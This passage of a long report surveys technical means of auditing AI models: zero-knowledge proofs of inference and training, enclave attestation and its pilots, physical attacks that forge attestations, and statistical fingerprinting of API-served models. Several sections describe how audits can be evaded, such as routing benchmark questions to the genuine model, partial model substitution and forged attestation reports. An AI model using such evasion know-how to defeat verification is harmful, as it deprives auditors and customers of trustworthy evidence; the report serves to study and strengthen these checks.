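Xia and colleagues reran several of these systems. DeepProve reached 89% of its reported speed on a similar processor. The public version of zkLLM needed 47.8 seconds per layer for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, longer than the published time for a model nearly twice the size. VeriLoRA took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as an ordinary fine-tuning step on the 7-billion-parameter model.

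They also found no single bottleneck. In VeriLoRA, proving values from committed data took 47% of the time for texts of 64 tokens and 26% for texts of 2,048 tokens. The share fell because the part that concerns the fixed weights takes about 11.5 seconds at any length. In other systems, other operations took most of the time. A chip that speeds up one operation may therefore do little to reduce the total time. Four changes meant to speed up zkLLM's software reduced its total time only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

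Two of their findings matter more to an auditor than the speed. In the version of zkLLM's code that they tested, someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass, because the code never tied the weight values to the claim. The fault is in the software, not the mathematics, but an auditor has to rely on the software. They also cite an attack on proofs that work as intended. A provider can choose weights that keep a large model's architecture but reduce its computation to that of a much smaller one, so the proof is valid even though customers don't get the large model they paid for.

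The company Attestable reported much faster proofs in August 2026, at 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100 chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything outsiders could run. This omission is serious because the method is meant to remove the need to trust the prover.

Song's own system samples the computation instead of proving all of it, and works with the floating-point numbers the server actually used, allowing for rounding at each operation. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a GPU. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default setting a provider can skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times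 as much work. Song argues that the default catches the usual ways of saving money, such as serving a smaller model, because they affect nearly all of the computation.

### Every training step, or only the finished model

A developer can prove that each training step followed the rules. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that extends the proof after every step, so the length of the run doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Kaizen took about 15 minutes per step on a small image-recognition network. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) tie LoRA steps to a committed data manifest and report 17 to 31 seconds per step. They combine the proofs into a single certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

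*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer cryptographically commits to the training data and the weights, then proves that training on the data produced the weights. This kind of proof connects the manifest to the weights, which signatures alone can't do. The auditor can later ask for any calculation over the data and weights, and the developer proves that the answer is correct. For example, an author could learn whether a book was in the training data without seeing the rest of the data.

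But proving time grows with the number of steps. At VeriLoRA's 250 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. A developer can also bias a model without breaking any rule, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the one whose result it likes. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a way to prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. The method works only for convex problems, where the error has no misleading local low points, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

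Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, published in October, also examine only the finished checkpoint, and their method does work for language models:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average error at predicting the next token, and an acceptable range.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts, too late for the developer to adapt the model to them.
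4. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the stated score.

The time needed to produce a proof doesn't depend on how long training took. For 512-token texts, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately, rather than a complete audit.

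Despite its name, zkLLMPoT doesn't prove anything about how a model was trained, so a developer could train on pirated books and still pass a test of general ability. An auditor who suspects a particular book can use a passage from it as the test text. An unusually low error suggests that the model has memorised the passage, but this is weaker evidence than a record of the training data. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers. An auditor can use it to check what a model can do, but still needs evidence about the training steps to establish where the model came from.

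### A design for frontier training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to get such evidence for a frontier run without proving the whole run. Their design combines ReplayAudit's sealed record and random challenges with proofs that keep the record private.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers the architecture and training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights.
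2. The auditor picks random documents from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. During training, the developer computes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and links them in a hash chain.
4. Devices on the network hash the traffic between servers, so that the developer can't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
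5. Once the auditor has signed the end of a stretch of the chain, the auditor picks steps and values from that stretch at random.
6. The developer reloads the stored weights for a chosen step, reruns it on GPUs and proves that the chosen values match both the published roots and the committed procedure.

The proof in the last step uses the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. It splits each number into three whole numbers (its sign, exponent and digits) and shows that every multiplication and addition followed the standard rounding rules. This avoids the problem of the rounded copy, but it rules out the shortcut with the random vector, so the proof has to recompute the chosen values one by one. The paper lists making the proofs work across different types of chip as one of thirteen open problems.

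The auditor would see only a hash of the training procedure, an improvement on earlier proofs of training. Balan and colleagues note that those proofs disclose the procedure because the public checking program contains it. The number of layers and the rough size of the model would still be visible.

A regulator could use the same proofs to enforce a limit on computing power. The developer commits to a maximum before training, and each proof carries a running total:

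F(t) = F(t − 1) + computation in step t, with F(t) ≤ maximum

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and currently relies on what developers report. A running total of operations would cover only the declared run, so a developer could exceed the threshold on a second, hidden cluster.

### Ten percent or 500,000-fold

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Making the run deterministic accounts for 1.6 to 8.2% and hashing for 0.5 to 1.5%. They contrast this with a roughly 500,000-fold overhead, a figure they attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the same run would cost about $50 trillion.

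The higher figure applies to existing methods, which prove every operation. The lower figure covers only preparing a run so that the developer can prove samples of it later. It excludes the proofs themselves, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add a fraction of a percent. Most of the saving comes from sampling. For example, checking 4,605 of the roughly 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product reduces the work about 3,600-fold. Building the rounding rules into the proof system, instead of simulating them in software, reduces it by another factor of about 11, for a total of roughly 40,000.

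The proposal offers a cheaper but weaker guarantee than a full proof, so it doesn't show that Baker and colleagues were wrong about what a full proof would cost. Even at the slowdown of at least 5,000-fold that Xia and colleagues measured for VeriLoRA, proving all of a $100 million run would cost at least half a trillion dollars. If the auditor picks the right step and matrix, 4,605 random checks will miss an error in 1% of the entries with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, but they will miss an error in 0.01% of the entries 63% of the time. As with replay, a developer who cheats in a single step will probably go undetected.

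Nobody has built the system. The overhead of determinism comes from tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips, and the total for the larger model is an extrapolation that assumes a simple way of dividing the work between chips. Splitting individual layers across chips, as large runs often do, would currently reduce the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89% in deterministic mode, and the routine that might fix this doesn't exist yet.

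Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built security chips. They say the riskiest step is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of the gradients) at a million parameters or more, and that nobody has demonstrated one. They must mean a proof in floating-point arithmetic, since they also cite a system that proved training steps in a finite field for networks with tens of millions of parameters. If a floating-point proof is impossible, they would have to rethink the whole protocol.

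The design also excludes mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, which its authors describe as later extensions. Without them, a proof of concept in 2029 might apply to a kind of training that leading developers no longer use on its own. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes rerunning samples on isolated machines as its main plan, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B" if they mature.

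### When the answer comes from outside the model

These proofs all concern calculations that the developer can write down in full. Some conclusions also depend on answers from outside the calculation, such as a doctor's opinion, a laboratory test or a web page. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026) that no general method can verify such conclusions in zero knowledge.

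They use the example of a company that claims its AI has designed a drug that passes every safety test, and wants to convince a partner without revealing the molecule. The claim can be represented by a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test, where 0 means a pass. The company's secret is the label of a row that contains only zeros. In the proof, the outside source is a random oracle, an idealised function that gives a random but fixed answer to every query. The table's entries are therefore independent coin flips, and a table with 20 columns and 2²⁰ rows has about a 37% chance of containing no all-zero row.

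Now suppose that no molecule passes, and a dishonest company picks a row at random and runs the honest proving program with zeros for every test in that row. The program sends exactly the messages it would send if the molecule had passed. The partner can detect the fraud only by asking the laboratory about that row, which requires knowing which molecule it is. Any method that reliably detects this fraud must therefore reveal which molecule passed when the company is honest.

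Letting the partner do more computation doesn't help, and neither does debate, in which a second AI argues against the first. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every computation of this kind. A real database has more structure than a random oracle, and some cases may allow a private proof.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a general way around the problem. If the outside source signs each question together with its answer, the company can prove that it knows a molecule and validly signed results that support the claim. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so a zero-knowledge proof can include it without showing the molecule or the results. The method needs only a standard assumption about hash functions. The laboratory still learns the molecule, and the partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and keep its key safe.

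This matters for AI agents, which search the web, query databases and run other programs before they answer. Suppose the chatbot in the patient's dispute had looked up the two medicines in an online database. Its operator could invent a database entry that calls the combination safe, run the real model on it and produce a valid proof of every step of the computation. Song's system has the same gap, and Song lists the truth of tool outputs among the things the system doesn't protect.

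A signature from the database would stop the operator from inventing the entry. The signature should also cover the time, because a real database changes and the operator could otherwise reuse an old answer that suited it better. It wouldn't show that the entry was medically correct. Few websites sign their content, and an ordinary secure connection lets the agent confirm that a page came from the right site but leaves no evidence that an auditor can check later. For tools that are programs or databases, Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could run the tool and sign its answers, but the auditor would then have to trust the chip maker.

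## Records vouched for by trusted hardware

A chip that can sign a tool's answers can also sign a record of the model's work. Some server processors can run a program in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the machine whose code and data the operator can't access, usually because its memory is encrypted. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it has loaded there. An auditor who trusts the processor then doesn't need a copy of the weights or a proof of every multiplication.

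Supporters think enclaves are the option closest to practical use because cloud companies already rent them out and they run at nearly normal speed. The GPU computes as fast as usual, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data sent between it and the main processor. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) put the usual slowdown at 5 to 7% in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting, so they have a commercial interest in a low figure, but even a slowdown several times larger would be tiny compared with that of zero-knowledge proofs. The think tank IFP adds that software checks are easy to undermine unless the hardware beneath them is secure.

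### From the chip's key to a signed report

Suppose an evaluator wants to run secret test questions on a developer's secret model, using a rented server. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe checks that each side carries out for itself:

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
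2. As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. This is called measured boot, and the hashes are called measurements.
3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
4. The evaluator sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the measurements and the enclave's public key.
5. The evaluator checks the signature, the random number (which rules out an old report) and the measurements. To learn what the measurements should be, the evaluator builds the same software from its source code or relies on someone who has done so.
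6. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts the questions so that only this enclave can read them. The developer makes the same checks and sends the weights.

Many processors combine the measurements into a hash chain, like the one in an append-only log. If the operator swaps in an operating system that allows remote login, the final value changes and the evaluator refuses to send the questions.

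Weights are usually too large to include in the software image, so the machine loads them after it starts. The measured software must then hash them as it loads them and include the hash in another signed report. The evaluator can rely on the hash only after checking that the software correctly computes it from the weights it loads.

A key server can make these checks automatically. The developer stores encrypted weights on someone else's machine, and the key server releases the decryption key only to approved software. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* demonstrates this rule with a manifest of approved measurements. The server released a key when the measurement was on the list and refused when the serving software had changed. The demonstration used synthetic attestations and a placeholder key, so it tested the decision rule but not the hardware.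 The full scheme also requires the enclave to renew its permission regularly, and to stop serving and erase the key if the permission lapses.

If an auditor ran the key server, that copy of the model could run only in software the auditor had approved. The developer could still run its own copy of the weights anywhere.

### Binding weights to a score or a reply

A signed report is more useful when it covers a result as well as the software. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer loads a model into an enclave, and the auditor loads a test program and its questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, program and questions. The statement then goes into a public log.

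When a user later sends a prompt, the serving enclave fetches this statement and stops if the hash of its own weights differs from the one in the statement. Otherwise it answers and signs a record containing the weight hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

Such a record would help in the patient's dispute about the two medicines. It contains a hash that the measured software computed from the weights actually loaded, which a reply signed with the operator's own key lacks. The operator could rerun the prompt until it got a signed "No", but it still couldn't dismiss the patient's signed "Yes".

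Schnabl and colleagues also use an enclave to compress a model and sign a statement linking the compressed file to the original. This would close the gap that Liu and Tsai found in compressed models, without requiring outsiders to repeat the compression. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then serve the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. Their results are a reason for caution, because the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the full-precision model scored 58.9% on a GPU. However, the two runs also differed in context size.

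The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. Each of three tests used 500 prompts.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave, full-precision model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the figure as 21.7, but this is the ratio between the second and third rows. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only 10%, though it doubled the price because it needed a larger rented machine. An enclave that includes a GPU avoids most of the expense.

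### Anthropic's design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a way to keep weights and prompts encrypted except while the model is using them. Most of Anthropic's serving software changes often, so the design leaves it outside the trusted part. A small program called the loader decrypts the data and passes it to the AI chip. The loader accepts only code signed by a build system that requires review by several engineers. A separate security chip measures the loader as it starts, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurement is right.

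Anthropic describes this as early research. Some AI chips don't fully support enclaves, so for now the company relies on its cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

The design protects weights from thieves and prompts from snooping employees. It offers much less to someone auditing Anthropic, because Anthropic writes the loader, approves the code and decides which machines the key server trusts. Anthropic says it is also exploring versions in which other parties validate the code and run their own key servers. An auditor running its own key server could refuse to release a key to software it had not checked.

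### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that receives them through an ordinary API might later train on them, even by accident. The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, a program that lets two organisations submit and approve code, then run it in an enclave on data that neither shows the other.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of secure enclaves with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The trial ran on an H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11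 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Both sides could see the model's architecture, which a real developer would probably want to hide.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot did not protect any real secrets. Government interest continued, and in March 2026 NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

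The first test with real secrets followed in August, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced an evaluation of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

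The test with AVERI ran on Google's cloud, on one H100 chip and an Intel processor. The attested software included PySyft and Google's program for running Gemini. Google could not see the prompts or the replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's replies and judged them. In PySyft's general procedure, code runs only after both sides have approved it, and whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

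According to the joint technical report by Trask and colleagues, the evaluators still had to take three things on trust:

- Part of Google's code for running the model remained closed. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact files because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

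An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider, the verifier of the attestation and the developer under test, so AVERI still had to trust Google. The pilot does show that two organisations will put real secrets into an enclave. To link the scores to the public Gemini service, an auditor would also need attested weight hashes from both the test and the servers that answer customers.

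### Measured code that stays closed

The closed code matters because an approved measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that attestation doesn't stop a program from exporting the weights if it is able to. A closed program could also copy the test prompts for later collection and still produce the same measurement every time.

As a partial remedy, Trask and colleagues propose that a developer black out the sensitive lines of its model code and have the enclave confirm that they call only operations on an approved list. This could work because even secret model code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two matrices, that are public and cannot access the network. Using this method for Gemini would have meant replacing Google's proprietary operations with open ones, which the team judged too large a task for the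 pilot.

A developer can also hire outsiders to read the code. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, a service that runs AI tasks for phones on Google's servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports the review, which took 100 person-days. Among other faults, the reviewers found a timing weakness that might reveal which user had sent a request, though they considered it hard to exploit. Google publishes a hash of each server program before the program handles traffic. An outsider who can see the measurements can therefore check that a program's hash was published, but not what the program does.

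An auditor could combine the two approaches by having a reviewer read the closed code in confidence and sign the hash of that version. Comparing the measurement with the signed hash would then show whether the running software is the version reviewed. Every update would need another review, which is one reason to keep the trusted part as small as Anthropic's loader.

The processor's lowest layers remain closed. Trask and colleagues accept this because every user of the hardware runs the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't alter it to target one of them.

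### Models of several terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which was enough for Flash-Lite. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each needs 4 terabytes, the memory of 50 such chips. The attested system must include all of those chips and protect the links between them. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation.

That limit has moved quickly. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company hosted the test, report that ordinary inference was 6.7% slower than on the same hardware without the enclave. When Pour Demain added a tool that copies out the model's internal activations, so an auditor can study how it reaches an answer, the slowdown from the enclave rose to 33.4%.

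The tool itself caused little of this. For each token, a GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of operations after a single instruction. The tool can't work during a replay, so the main processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions over the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording for all the layers the auditor isn't examining.

NVIDIA's newer hardware extends the enclave to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production and recommends it for trillion-parameter models. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's enclave technology. A 4-terabyte model spread over 72 GPUs takes about 56 gigabytes on each, so size alone no longer rules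 out serving it from an enclave.

Training is harder because a frontier run uses many racks. After the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues also warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal proprietary details of a model.

### Dependence on the chip maker

Anyone who obtained a chip's secret numbers or the maker's certification keys could sign false reports. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs object to enclaves for this reason. In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell and that a government could force them to hand the keys over.

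Anderson and colleagues consider some trust in the hardware unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that runs the model could build in a way to extract the data, and methods that compute on encrypted data are still many orders of magnitude too slow for AI. They conclude that Private AI Compute gives strong protection against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole, which designs the AI chips. That may be enough for a phone user, but an auditor usually needs protection against the whole company, so an attestation rooted in the developer's own chips is weak evidence.

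Schnabl and colleagues reply that the parties can repeat an audit on enclaves from several makers and decide later which to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If each of three makers has an independent 10% chance of having been compromised, there is a 0.1% chance that all three enclaves could sign the same false result, but a 27.1% chance that at least one could leak the weights or the questions. Using several makers therefore suits an open model with public test questions better than a secret model.

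### Physical attacks

Since September 2025, researchers have published several attacks that break enclaves through physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, works against the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. It also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on those enclaves. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the equipment costs about $1,000, and the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A developer who did the same could produce a genuine-looking record for a model that never ran.

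The manufacturers don't promise to prevent this. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of its enclave technology and that it plans no fix. Intel also considers them out of scope. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against the most capable attackers, notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. It also notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a processor's enclave to isolate their memory.

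Defenders answer that large data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks, so few attackers could reach a server. This is a good reply for a company that rents machines from an independent cloud provider, but it doesn't help an auditor when the developer owns the data centre, because the guards then work for the developer.

An attestation may not show which building the machine is in. According to the forum post, a report from one of Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines carries no Google signature, so a machine in somebody's basement could produce the same report. Microsoft and Amazon sign for their machines, and Google signs for Confidential Space, the service used in the Gemini pilot. Intel has published a standard way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but had not released the tools when the post appeared. Such a signature would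 be most useful to an auditor if the operator were independent of the developer.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to keep out physical attackers, but the post also describes Amazon's Nitro system as having no memory encryption. If so, their prototype depends on Amazon's physical security as well as its keys.

### Enclosures that detect tampering

Another response is to protect the chip physically. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for tamper protection around the parts of an AI chip that hold unencrypted data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a sealed enclosure for the AI chip, its memory and an extra "guarantee processor" that encrypts and signs the enclosure's output. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the chips' secrets, including the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing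 microscopic fuses.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares putting a guarantee processor in one enclosure with spreading many small security circuits across the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to harden, but the whole system fails if an attacker defeats the processor inside it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers enclosures for anything from a single chip to a rack or more. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the hardware immediately when it detects tampering, as some certified devices that protect cryptographic keys do. A tamper-evident enclosure only leaves visible traces, which is enough if inspectors visit and nobody has to stop misuse immediately. The seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear materials could be fairly simple to adapt, and data centres typically have cameras already.

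Seals and cameras work with today's chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats full tamper-proofing as helpful but not essential, as long as nobody can secretly disable the chip's check on the software it starts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on guards and inspections, in a design that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chips.

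## Identifying a model and its training data from outside

Enclaves, seals and inspections work only if the developer gives outsiders access. A customer who suspects a service of substituting a cheaper model, or an author who thinks a company trained on a pirated book, usually has no such access. They can still question the model as paying users and look for traces of its identity and training data in the answers.

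The main argument for such tests is that the party under audit doesn't choose what to record, can't delay the audit, and may not know about it. An auditor can therefore test people who would never sign a manifest, such as a thief or an unlicensed reseller. DiFR and TOPLOC are more sensitive, but they need the provider's help.

Any edit to a model's files changes its weight hash, whereas a statistical fingerprint should survive fine-tuning or compression. How much change it should survive depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who pays for a full-precision model wants a test that detects compression, while a developer looking for its stolen weights wants one that still works after compression. Fingerprint tests also have a false-positive rate, which is how often they flag an honest party, and a power, which is how often they catch a dishonest one.

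### Testing which model an API serves

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the customer's suspicion into a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies to each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. Sampling makes individual replies vary, so the test compares averages:

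difference = (similarity within the service's replies) + (similarity within the trusted replies) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two replies from the service agree at 8 positions on average, two trusted replies also agree at 8, and a service reply and a trusted reply agree at only 6. The difference is 8 + 8 − 2 × 6 = 4, whereas identical models would give a value near 0. To test whether chance could produce a 4, the auditor randomly divides all the replies into two new sets, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a difference of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

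In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers of Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as another model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A watermark or a faulty setting also changes the replies, so a mismatch does not prove that a provider cheated, but only two of the providers disclosed any such change.

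This result is now mainly of historical interest, partly because later work found easy ways for providers to pass the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a provider that sent only a fifth of its requests to a compressed model. The test's power fell to about 5%, no better than flagging endpoints at random. Classifiers that recognise a model by its style did no better than chance at telling a compressed model from the original. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

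Comparing replies word for word doesn't identify a model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with random sampling switched off, and the replies never exactly matched those of a local copy. Log-probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model, gave a much stronger signal. But the auditor needs a reference copy of the model, and few providers return more than a handful of these figures.

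### One-word answers, random strings and surprising replies

Three methods from 2026 extract more information from the text alone. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asks the model for a single word, with prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models strongly favour certain answers. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly gave 53. The full set has ten questions in four languages, on topics such as colours, animals and cities. The auditor compares the distribution of answers with one collected earlier from a trusted source.

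Bruckner collected answers from 165 models for about $34. With the full set of questions, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models and accepts impostors at the same rate, that rate is 7.3%. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 endpoints serving the right model, so most of the flags would be false. The impostors in this experiment were mostly unrelated to the models they replaced, whereas a dishonest provider would more likely substitute a cheaper, related model.

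Honest deployments of the same model also differ. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of deployments, each pair running the same model at two providers, and 10 were further apart than some pairs of different models. The method excludes models that always reason before answering, including many current frontier models, because their answers come from a different process. Developers' updates can also make a stored fingerprint out of date.

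*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, which asks a model for random digits or strings and looks for patterns such as repeated symbols. It is designed to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model on only some requests, and it calculates the number of queries before the audit begins. Suppose the cheaper model gives a telltale answer half the time, the genuine one almost never does, and the provider substitutes the cheaper model on 10% of requests. Each query then has a 5% chance of exposing the provider. The chance of seeing no telltale answer in m queries is 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% after 59 queries.

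If the provider halves the share of requests it sends to a cheaper model, the auditor needs about twice as many queries to detect the substitution, but only if the cheaper model gives answers that the genuine one hardly ever gives. If the two models give the same answers in slightly different proportions, the auditor needs four times as many queries, and a small amount of substitution soon becomes impractical to detect.

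Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with a different difficulty, which is that honest providers choose their own sampling temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repetition. Their method needs the weights of the advertised model. The auditor runs each reply through the model and calculates

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise adds up how unlikely the model considered each token. If the model expects a total of 150 for a reply, with a standard deviation of 12, and the actual total is 195, then z is 3.75. The auditor first adjusts the temperature so that the scores centre on zero, which absorbs most of the effect of an honest provider's settings. It then counts the replies with z above 3. A cheaper model tends to produce a few replies that remain surprising at any temperature. The auditor sets the permitted number by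 running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. In one test the limit was 7 replies out of 200.

Mei and colleagues gave an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test the same allowance for honest settings. With that allowance, the adapted test never detected a provider that substituted 10% of 200 short replies.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Requests | Reported accuracy | Where it fails |
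|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A trusted copy or endpoint | 250 | Median power of 77% in simulations, with 5% false positives | Substitution on some requests only |
| Bruckner | A trusted endpoint | About 120 | Equal error rate of 10.6% | Models that always reason first; updated models |
| IRIS | A trusted endpoint and samples from likely substitutes | 80 | 85% power at 30% substitution, with 1.7% false positives | Close relatives, which the 85% excludes |
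| API-TAIL | The model's weights | 200 | At least 69% power at 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% false positives | The previous release of the same model |

These figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. API-TAIL's weakness matters most in practice, because an older release is an obvious substitute. In one setting with long replies, the method detected an older version of Qwen at most 7% of the time, even when that version answered a quarter of the requests. Doubling the number of requests didn't help. The need for weights also rules out closed models, unless the developer tests its resellers itself.

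Some services misrepresent their models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin's summary, about 45.8% of the endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and one sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of a small open model, GLM-4-9B. The study also used Gao and colleagues' test, but notes that passing it doesn't certify an endpoint, because the result covers only the sampled replies. Fingerprints can also be imitated.

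### Hidden units and the descent of a model

When a company fine-tunes a rival's open model to sell as its own, the fine-tuning changes the model's replies, so a test for identical replies won't detect the copying. If the suspect model's weights are public, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers a much stronger test, based on a symmetry in how neural networks are built.

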